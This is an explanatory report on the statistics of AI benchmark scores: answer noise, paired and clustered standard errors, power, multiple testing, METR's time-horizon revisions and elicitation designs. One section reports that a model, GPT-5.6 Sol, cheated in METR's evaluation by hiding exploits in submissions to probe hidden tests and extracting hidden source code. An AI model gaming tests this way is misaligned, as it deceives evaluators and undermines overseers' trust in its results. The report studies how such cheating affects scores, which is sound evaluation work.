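When the same model is rerun with the same settings on the same tasks, $p_{new}$ and $p_{old}$ are equal on every question, so the first term is zero and the error of the difference should include only answer noise. The interval around the first score is a poor guide to how much the score might change in such a rerun, because it also includes question noise, which cannot make two runs on the same questions differ.

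If the model or the prompt has changed, the types of noise to include in the error estimate depend on the claim. In NIST's terms, a claim about benchmark accuracy requires only answer noise, while a claim about generalized accuracy requires both answer noise and question noise.

Repeated runs on one set of questions cannot measure question noise. In a hypothetical case from Wang, two models each saw about half of a 100-question benchmark, at random, during training, and one happened to see a few more questions than the other. That model will score higher in every rerun, even though it is no better at anything else.

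Wang found that answer noise is usually larger than question noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang used about 1,000 answers per model to each problem, and the standard error from question noise was typically less than half of that from answer noise. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Averaging several answers per question can therefore reduce the total noise a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical comparison needs a gap of 12 points to reach significance with an unpaired test and one answer per question. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

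With only one attempt per question, nobody can tell how much of the 2.77-point standard error in the 200-question example comes from each source. If question noise were half as large as answer noise, the 95% margins around the gain would be:

| Claim about | One attempt per question | Ten attempts per question |
|---|---:|---:|
| These 200 questions | ±4.9 points | ±1.5 points |
| Such questions in general | ±5.4 points | ±2.9 points |

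Even an unlimited number of attempts would leave a margin of ±2.4 points on the general claim.

Answer noise isn't always larger than question noise. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of software repair with machine-checked proofs, reports four repetitions of several settings for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 500 tasks. Two settings differed by 5 points in the main repetition, with 30 tasks solved only by the better setting and 5 only by the other. The paired formula gives a standard error of 1.16 points. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.98 points over the four repetitions, which directly estimates the answer noise. Subtracting variances leaves about 0.6 points for question noise. For two settings 11.4 points apart, the same arithmetic gives 0.8 for answer noise and about 1.4 for question noise. Four repetitions are too few for precise figures, but the pattern makes sense because a large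 improvement seldom helps equally on every task.

*SWE-Proof* also applies two tests to the 5-point difference. A t-test on the four repeated differences gives a P value of 0.0035, and McNemar's test on the main repetition gives 0.00002. The t-test uses only four numbers, and its error includes only answer noise because the tasks never change, so it supports a claim about those 500 tasks.

An evaluator with ten attempts per question should average them first, then take one difference per question. Treating the attempts as 2,000 independent answers would make the standard error too small. With only a few attempts per question, the averages still contain some answer noise, which distorts the estimate of question noise unless the evaluator subtracts it. In Wang's test with five attempts on MATH500, failing to subtract it left a typical error of 70% in the estimated variance, even with 2,000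 questions.

Evaluators sometimes lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can turn answer noise into question noise, which averaging cannot remove. Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this advice. Most of the noise was answer noise at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both temperatures. A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of how models read diagrams, three identical requests at temperature zero never returned identical text.

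### What happens in actual reruns

*Seeing vs. Counting* shows how far a score can move with no deliberate change. Sending the same prompts twice in one session changed the result on 7 of 60 pairs of problems. Between two runs of one method, the number of pairs solved rose from 43 to 50 with one way of computing the answer and fell from 49 to 42 with another.

Yang and Wang's study of impossible designs includes retests of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For each retest, they report the McNemar P value and whether the new rejection rate fell inside the first run's 95% interval. The retest rates were inside the intervals, but Opus 5 gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18 impossible disks, and Gemini on 15.

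Neither check would have detected a change in Opus 5's rejection rate. It had rejected 9 of the 18 disks in the first run, which gives an interval from 29% to 71%. If seven verdicts changed and the new rate was still inside that interval, the changes must have split 4 to 3 or 5 to 2, for which McNemar's P value is 1 or 0.45 respectively. The overall rate was stable as far as 18 disks can show, but about two in five individual verdicts changed. Anyone who relies on a model's answer to a particular problem therefore needs a count of how many verdicts agreed between runs.

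The two checks give different results in a later round of the same study. Opus 5 went from rejecting 9 of the 18 disks to rejecting 13, and Claude Haiku 5.5 went from 12 to 17. Both new rates are outside the first run's interval, so checking against that interval would have signalled two changes. The paired test could not confirm either one, because McNemar's P value cannot be lower than 0.125 with a net change of four disks, or 0.06 with a net change of five. Yang and Wang still caution that the served models may have changed between rounds, and they base their conclusions about answer formats on runs collected at the same time.

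A significant result from a paired test can also fail to replicate. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), an earlier study by the same two researchers, compared newer and older versions of Claude models on 21 problems with a planted flaw. Opus 5 rejected 15 that Opus 4.8 accepted, and the reverse happened once. The P value, adjusted for the number of tests, was 0.0026. A new collection, begun about a day later with the same prompts and reported model identifier, gave a split of 2 to 0, which is no evidence of a difference. In that collection, Opus 5 rejected 12 of the full set of 30 problems, compared with 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. A similar gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 did replicate, with a split of 9 to 0 on the ten problems that could be compared.

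Yang and Wang cannot tell whether the provider changed Opus 5 or whether its answers simply vary more than three runs had shown. Either way, McNemar's test assumes that chance affects each question independently. Something that affects a whole session can shift many answers at once, and adding questions to that session will not average it out. Repeating both runs on several days would show how large such shifts are. Alternating calls between the two versions within a session would keep a shift from favouring one of them. *Seeing vs. Counting* alternated calls in this way after its first experiment had compared methods on different days.

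### When questions come in groups

Luck also has a shared component when several questions concern the same passage, template or software project. For such benchmarks Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring them. The paired version is

$$SE_{clustered}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $c$ runs over the groups. Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error of a single score 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

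Suppose the 200 questions in the example cover 50 passages, with four questions on each. In the worst case, the 24 gains are all the questions on six passages and the eight losses are all the questions on two others. The clustered standard error is then 5.54 points, double the earlier figure, and the interval for the gain runs from about −3 to 19 points. Counted by passage, there are six gains and two losses, which gives a McNemar P value of 0.29. In this case, the 200 questions provide no more information about the change than 50 unrelated ones would. If the gains and losses were scattered across the passages, the original standard error would be about right. A passage that is equally hard for both runs doesn't inflate the standard error, because its difficulty cancels in the differences.

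The formula needs many groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school maths problem. With 100 problems from 100 templates, scores from repeated draws had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary interval's width barely changed, so the share of intervals that contained the score on the full pool fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of clustered standard errors, raised that share only to 85%. For 40 tasks from just two software projects in SWE-bench Verified, resampling whole projects gave a share of 53%. With one project the share was zero, because there was nothing to resample.

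Qiu's remedy is to estimate the similarity within groups from earlier results and multiply the ordinary standard error by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between marks in the same group. This is a standard formula from survey research. The correlation was 0.74 for the maths templates, so ten variants per template make the standard error 2.8 times as large. For software projects it was only about 0.04. The wider intervals contained the target in 93% to 98% of draws when the score was the share solved on a single attempt. They did less well when a problem counted as solved after any of 16 attempts. Qiu studied single scores, so an evaluator who borrows the method for a revision should use the correlation between differences.

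### Small benchmarks, low power and many tests

The usual standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many AI benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They drew 100 true success rates at random, and for each one simulated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and much less often with fewer. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain.

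In their paired simulations, the standard and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks, as were clustered intervals in a separate simulation with grouped questions. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. For paired comparisons, they favour a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the runs. Wang accepts that the approximation is poor on small benchmarks, but thinks the errors at 100 questions matter only for very small P values.

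In the 200-question example, the choice of test hardly matters, since the approximate P value is 0.004 and the exact one is 0.007. It matters more if a new run gains five questions out of 20 and loses none. The standard paired formula then gives a P value of 0.01, while the exact McNemar test gives 0.06. The exact test is safer here because it does not use the normal approximation, but it can never give a P value below 0.05 with fewer than six discordant questions.

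A small benchmark may also be unable to detect the change in question. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed,

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest change worth detecting and $\omega^2$ is the question noise. The two $\sigma^2$ terms are the answer noise of the two runs, which have $K_A$ and $K_B$ attempts per question. The square of the first bracket is about 7.85 for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. In one of Miller's examples, with no answer noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, detecting a 3-point change takes about 970 questions. In another, with 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

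By the same formula, the paired test in the 200-question example can detect a change of about 7.8 points. If the true gain is 8 points, the paired test would detect it in about 82% of such comparisons and the unpaired test in about 36%. To detect a gain of 4 points, the evaluator would need around 750 questions with the same variance. To claim that two runs agree, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance.

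Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 50 questions instead of 200, the standard error would be 5.5 points, and only an observed gain of about 11 points or more would be significant. If the true gain were 8 points, every significant gain would therefore overstate it.

When evaluators revise many numbers at once, some differences will look significant by chance. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each P value by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict and controls the overall risk of a false alarm equally well. It multiplies the smallest P value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. If the 200-question benchmark were one of ten in a revision and its P value of 0.007 were the smallest, the adjusted value would be 0.07.

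This protection can make a large gain statistically non-significant. In Yang and Wang's study of impossible designs, Haiku 5.5 rejected 18 of 20 flawed beams when the prompt set a confidence target, up from 7 without it. The discordant split was 12 to 1, and the P value rose from 0.0034 to 0.12 after Holm's adjustment for all 40 comparisons in the study. The interval for the gain was 24 to 74 percentage points, which is a good reason to repeat the comparison on new designs rather than dismiss it. An evaluator who names one comparison in advance as the test of an earlier claim does not need to adjust its P value.

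An unplanned rerun shows the value of naming comparisons in advance. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes a team that lost some of its result files and repeated 128 model calls from identical inputs for $1.19. The verdicts on all preregistered hypotheses stayed the same, but an upper limit on one effect rose from 0.039 to 0.056, and a secondary comparison was significant in only one of the two runs.

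## Did METR's revisions overturn its earlier time horizons?

Only one of METR's two relevant revisions to its time horizons showed that earlier figures were wrong. In March 2026, METR corrected an analysis mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In January, it had changed the set of tasks, so the horizons before and after that change measure slightly different things. Both revisions left most of the new values inside the old confidence intervals, so the intervals are a poor guide to which revision corrected an error.

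### From task results to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a separate curve for each model,

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success at a task of length $t$ and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. It also fixes the 80% horizon, which is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. With a slope of 1, a model with a four-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of one hour.

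METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR computes each confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. Because the families included vary between draws, the interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had built its suite from a fresh set of tasks. METR runs the bootstrap independently for each model, so the published intervals don't show how the errors of two models, or two suites, are correlated.

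### From 170 tasks to 228

In January 2026, METR replaced its first task suite, now called TH1, with a larger one called TH1.1. It removed 15 of the 170 tasks, added 73 and altered 53 of those it kept. The number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had estimates from TH1. The table compares the two estimates for some of these models, including GPT-4 1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. The last column gives $z$ from a test on the logarithms of the two estimates, which it treats as independent.

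| Quantity | TH1 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) | New value inside old interval? | $z$ |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 min (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5) | No | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) | Yes | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) | Yes | 0.1 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | Yes, narrowly | 1.4 |

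The old and new intervals overlap in every row, so the overlap rule finds no change. Checking whether each new value falls within the old interval flags only GPT-4 1106. The independent test flags no model. Even for GPT-4 1106, whose horizon fell by 57%, the P value is about 0.11, so the fall could be due to chance.

This is too lenient because, as METR points out, its intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 tasks in TH1, 102 of them unchanged. Much of the luck in the choice of tasks therefore cancels when the two are compared, as in a paired test.

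METR does not report the correlation between the errors in its earlier and revised estimates. The fall in GPT-4 1106's time horizon would be significant at the 5% level if that correlation were above about 0.32, the change in doubling time if it were above about 0.47, and GPT-5's rise if it were above about 0.81. Opus 4.5's change is too small to be significant at any correlation.

A rough guess at the true figure is possible. If a horizon behaved like a plain average over independent tasks, two suites of 170 and 228 tasks with 102 in common would have a correlation of

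$$\frac{102}{\sqrt{170\times 228}}\approx 0.52.$$

This leaves out the altered tasks, which would raise it, and the randomness of separate attempts, which would lower it. At 0.52, $z$ for GPT-4 1106 is 2.3 and the P value is about 0.02. So the fall in its horizon is probably more than luck, though a horizon isn't really an average and the calculation shouldn't be given much weight.

A joint bootstrap would replace the guess. METR has published the data from both suites, so anyone could run it:

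1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, from all those in either suite.
2. Draw tasks within each family, and let each task keep its results from every suite it belongs to.
3. Draw attempts separately for the old and new runs, because luck in the attempts is not shared.
4. Fit both curves and record the ratio of the new horizon to the old.

After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios gives an interval for the change. If the interval excludes 1, chance is a poor explanation for the change. For the doubling time, each repetition has to use the same draw of tasks for every model and refit both trend lines. A test of only whether these two particular suites give different horizons would skip the first two steps and resample the attempts alone, which would make the interval narrower still.

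If the joint bootstrap did find a clear change, it would mean that the two suites produce different estimates, which METR already believes. According to METR, the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and the revision slightly changed the quantity it estimates. METR attributes only a small share of the change to the new evaluation software it introduced at the same time. In the terms used earlier, this is mainly a changed instrument, so a horizon of 138 minutes on the TH1 tasks and one of 214 minutes on the TH1.1 tasks can both be right.

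However, the revisions also corrected some errors. METR says the tasks it removed or modified were generally confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored, and it gave 26 of them new human times. To the extent that TH1 horizons relied on faulty tasks, they were wrong by METR's own standard. An analyst could easily isolate part of this error by taking the old transcripts, dropping the 15 removed tasks, putting in the new human times for the 13 tasks where nothing else changed, and refitting. The resulting shift would measure that part of the error without adding new randomness.

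The change in trend has bigger consequences than the change in any one horizon. The estimates fell for both re-estimated versions of GPT-4 and rose by 7% to 55% for all five models from 2025. Together these changes steepen the trend, though they aren't independent evidence, because the same new tasks affect all seven estimates. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grow by a factor of about 6.9 a year instead of about 4.6. Anyone who based a forecast on the earlier rate has reason to redo it, even though the two intervals overlap.

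The longer trend barely changed, with a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards on either suite. But METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their TH1 values in both fits. Because the two fits share their three earliest points, their close agreement is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it appears.

### The mistake corrected in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code did not find the best-fitting curve described above. It contained an extra term that penalized steep slopes, a technique called regularization. As a METR research note of that month explains, the code maximized

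$$C\cdot\text{(weighted log-likelihood)}-\beta^2,$$

with $C$ set to 10. The penalty made every fitted curve a little too flat.

A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks and the data fix its curve at that point. The curve then falls to 50% at eight hours with a slope of 1, and at about 9.3 hours with a slope of 0.9. The horizon grows by 17% although the model solves no more tasks. If the data instead fix a weak model's curve at 20% on ten-minute tasks, the same flattening lowers its horizon from 2.5 minutes to about 2.1. METR found this pattern in its results, with the 50% horizons too high for strong models and too low for weak ones.

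Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is small compared with the width of their intervals. A 20% cut would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, still far above its interval's lower limit of 170. A test that treated the two figures as separate samples would give a $z$ of about 0.4.

The test is irrelevant here, as it was for the broken grader described earlier, because both figures come from the same attempts at the same tasks. The interval reflects uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, so the uncorrected value can be wrong even if the interval contains the corrected one. The error also ran in the same direction for all strong models, so adding more of them would not have averaged it out. At a doubling time of 131 days, 20% is about six weeks of progress.

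The January comparison of TH1 and TH1.1 came before the fix, so both columns contain the mistake. The mistake distorts the ratio between the two values less than it distorts either value alone.

Regularization can improve predictions, but METR says it had no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero. When the note pulled them towards their average instead, predictions for unseen tasks improved, and they were best with a single slope for all models. So METR's corrected method, which fits a slope for each model, is not the best predictor either. But that is a disagreement about which method to use, whereas the error before March was that METR's code did not match the method it meant to use.

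### How much the choice of curve matters

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, shows how far reasonable analysis choices can move a horizon. Its corrected horizon is about 12 hours. Horizons for the strongest models depend most on the analyst's assumptions because the suite has few tasks those models fail. No task is longer than 30 hours, and of the 31 that take eight hours or more, only five have human times that METR measured, while the rest have estimates.

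The logistic curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts near-certain success on the shortest tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success is penalized ten times as heavily as one where it gives 50%. The fit reduces these penalties by flattening the curve, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. It fell because the curve could now be steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

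METR's note tried about a dozen other curves, among them ones with thicker tails, a shared slope, a cap on reliability just below 100%, and simple running averages. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. It also varied the data:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
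| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Cap all human times at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in the human times | About 30% lower for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |

The last row estimates the effect of errors in task length. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the top horizons. To gauge this inflation, the note's author added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The range is wide because this extends the trend into a region with no data.

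These results are not corrections like the March fix. The alternative curves are different methods of estimating the same quantity, and leaving out the public tasks changes the quantity a little. Most of the results fall inside the published interval, but they are mostly lower than the published estimate, so a single figure for Opus 4.6 should probably be below 12 hours. Adding the reductions together would be a mistake, because several of them address the same weakness at the long end of the task suite.

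### Can the suite tell the strongest models apart?

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that the published interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The January interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under 3 hours to just over 12. In April 2026, contributors to the online forum LessWrong disputed whether overlaps like this mean that METR's suite can no longer distinguish between models.

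There are good reasons to think it can't. A test that treats the two horizons as independent gives a $z$ of only about 1.1. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. The leave-out test above adds to the doubt, because a handful of tasks accounts for nearly five hours of Opus 4.6's horizon. Its drop without the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the scores appear legitimate to METR.

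However, both models attempted the same tasks, and the intervals don't account for this. The models could be easy to rank even if their absolute horizons are very uncertain, so the comparison should be paired, using either task-by-task results or a bootstrap that resamples the same tasks for both models.

This second argument is correct about the statistics, since overlapping intervals do not show that the suite has stopped distinguishing between models. But pairing results by task reduces the error less when comparing horizons than when comparing average scores. Opus 4.5's horizon depends mostly on tasks of several hours and Opus 4.6's on even longer tasks, so their errors come partly from different tasks. The correlation between those errors would have to be about 0.8 for the gap between the published horizons to be significant.

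The two sides are also addressing different claims. Results on shared tasks can show that Opus 4.6 is the better model on this suite, which is enough to rank the models. Claiming that its horizon is twice as long, or that progress has sped up, requires a reliable estimate of how far apart the two models' horizons are, and the suite has too few long tasks to provide one. METR acknowledged this limit on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

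### When the result depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026) reported that in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's horizon on TH1.1 depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated cheating, a problem that bootstrapping does not address. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold.

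An evaluator can count a run with cheating as a failure, leave it out, or accept it as a success. A made-up case shows how much can hang on this. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. If the fitted curve has a slope of 1 and passes through the resulting success rate, the horizons are as follows:

| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
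|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 40% | 5.3 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 10.7 hours |
| Count as successes | 70% | 18.7 hours |

The three figures differ because they estimate different quantities, not because of sampling error, so a significance test cannot settle which one to use, and more attempts would only make each more precise. Counting cheating runs as failures measures how often the model succeeds within the rules. This may understate what the model can do, since it might also have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes measures something closer to its ability to pass by any means. For estimating the length of software task a model can do, counting them as failures seems the most defensible,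 provided the report also gives the other two figures.

Reviewers may also miss some of the cheating, which would make the first figure too high. Revising it after a more careful reading of the same transcripts would be a correction like the one in March. METR believes that the prompts in its scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so a run with different prompts might give a different horizon even if the model's ability to solve the tasks honestly were the same.

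### The re-analyses and the new suite of late 2026

Two statisticians at Berkeley returned to the TH1.1 data in October 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time. Their simpler model is

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t),$$

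where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$ and $f$ is a flexible curve that all 26 models share. METR's method amounts to making $f$ a straight line. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, lets tasks in a family resemble each other, and allows for repeated attempts at a task tending to succeed or fail together.

The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so half-hour tasks in this suite are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

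The largest revision in the January table cut GPT-4 1106's horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both values lie in the flat region, so the 57% drop may correspond to almost no difference in what the model can do. GPT-5's rise from 138 to 214 minutes is smaller in percentage terms and has a weaker test result, but it falls in a range where extra minutes reflect a difference in capability. A percentage change in a horizon is therefore a bad measure of how serious a revision is unless one also knows where on the scale it happened.

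Nguyen and Fithian's method predicts held-out results better than METR's does, so where the two differ, theirs probably gives the better estimates from the TH1.1 data. The new estimates don't undermine the claim that horizons have grown exponentially. The fitting does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the growth.

A second re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), examined how long people took to complete the tasks. METR averages the times of people who finished a task and treats the result as exact. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons made the intervals 14% wider. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own adjustment for noise lowers them, so the two corrections may partly cancel, but nobody seems to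 have put both into one model.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. This is expected, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratios between models stay the same. The trend changes only if that factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have used stronger programmers to time the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, but could not test this with the published data.

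METR moved to a new suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the new tests that call for judgement. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

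For models near or beyond the 16-hour limit, horizons from TH2 should replace those from TH1.1, which has hardly any tasks that such models fail. Weaker models' TH1.1 horizons still describe how they did on the TH1.1 tasks, and a different horizon on TH2 would not make them wrong. The ratio between an old model's horizon on one suite and a new model's horizon on the other can't be read as progress without bridging runs, in which old models attempt the new tasks or new models attempt the old ones.

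The new doubling time of 3.6 months can't be compared directly with METR's original figure, because the two cover different periods. The original figure was about seven months, for models from 2019 to 2025, which makes the new one look like a dramatic acceleration. Newsroom America describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, which would make the change a minor update. Even on TH1.1 alone, the estimate depends on the period, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure, about 110 days, lies between the two. To find out whether TH2 has changed the estimated rate of progress, an analyst would have to fit both suites to the same models over the same dates, with the same draws of any tasks they share.

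## How can a change in elicitation be separated from a change in the model?

An evaluator can separate a change in elicitation from a change in the model by running both models under both kinds of elicitation. Many revisions include only two of the four results: the old model with the old prompts and tools, and the new model with the new ones. The difference between those two results combines the effects of both changes.

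### The two-by-two design

Suppose an evaluator does all four runs on the same 200 tasks, with one attempt at each:

| | Old elicitation | New elicitation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 30% | 45% |
| New model | 38% | 55% |

The other two cells are needed to divide the 25-point rise, from 30% to 55%, between the new elicitation and the new model. Changing the elicitation first adds 15 points to the old model's score, and replacing the model then adds 10. Replacing the model first adds 8 points under the old elicitation, and the new elicitation then adds 17.

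Both splits are correct. They differ because the new elicitation helps the new model slightly more than the old one, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$55-45-38+30=2 \text{ points}.$$

An evaluator who wants a single split can average the two orders, which attributes 16 points to the elicitation and 9 to the model. The report should still include all four scores, because the average hides the interaction. When the interaction is small, its direction can depend on the scale. Here the new elicitation adds more points to the new model's score, but it multiplies the old model's score by a larger factor (1.50, compared with 1.45 for the new model).

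The paired formula from earlier gives the standard error of each contrast. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the marks of any two runs, which is Wang's rule of thumb.

| Contrast | Size (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Headline gap | 25 | 3.4 | 18 to 32 |
| Elicitation, on the old model | 15 | 3.4 | 8 to 22 |
| Elicitation, on the new model | 17 | 3.5 | 10 to 24 |
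| Model, under the old elicitation | 8 | 3.3 | 1 to 15 |
| Model, under the new elicitation | 10 | 3.5 | 3 to 17 |
| Interaction | 2 | 4.9 | −8 to 12 |

The headline gap, at 7.4 standard errors, is by far the strongest result in the table, but it is the only one that gives no information about the cause. The interaction is the hardest to estimate because it combines the noise of all four runs. The evaluator would need about 9,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction. A non-significant interaction on 200 tasks is therefore poor evidence that the elicitation helps both models equally.

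Suppose the first report on the old model gave its score as 30% and claimed that serious effort at elicitation would not raise it above 35%. Under the new elicitation, the old model reached 45%, with an interval from 38% to 52%. As in the earlier example of cyberattack tasks, this overturns the upper limit but not the original score. The new model's scores have no bearing on either claim. A claim that the new model is better still holds, but its lead is 8 to 10 points rather than 25.

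### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time as its task suite. It moved from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the move, METR compared five models' results on the old tasks under both systems.

| Model | Horizon under Vivaria (95% interval) | Horizon under Inspect (95% interval) | Change |
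|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 min (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (29 to 94) | 59 min (27 to 114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 min (49 to 171) | 78 min (39 to 150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min (56 to 247) | 164 min (71 to 437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min (104 to 1,285) | 270 min (106 to 1,258) | −7% |

The intervals overlap for every model, but METR also ran a paired t-test on each model's task scores, and GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. If the software made no difference, five independent tests would give two or more false positives only about 2% of the time. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's version elicited slightly better performance.

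The t-test was significant for o3, whose horizon fell 17%, but not for Sonnet 4.5, whose horizon rose 34%. This can happen because the t-test compares average scores over all the tasks, whereas the horizon depends mostly on tasks that the model solves about half the time. A few lucky successes on long tasks can lengthen a horizon without changing the average much. The test therefore shows that the software affected o3's average score, but it doesn't test the change in o3's horizon.

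METR also compared the systems task by task. Vivaria gave the higher average on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31. METR attributes this uneven split to GPT-4o and o3. The difference was statistically significant on three tasks, and METR found no systematic pattern in the outliers.

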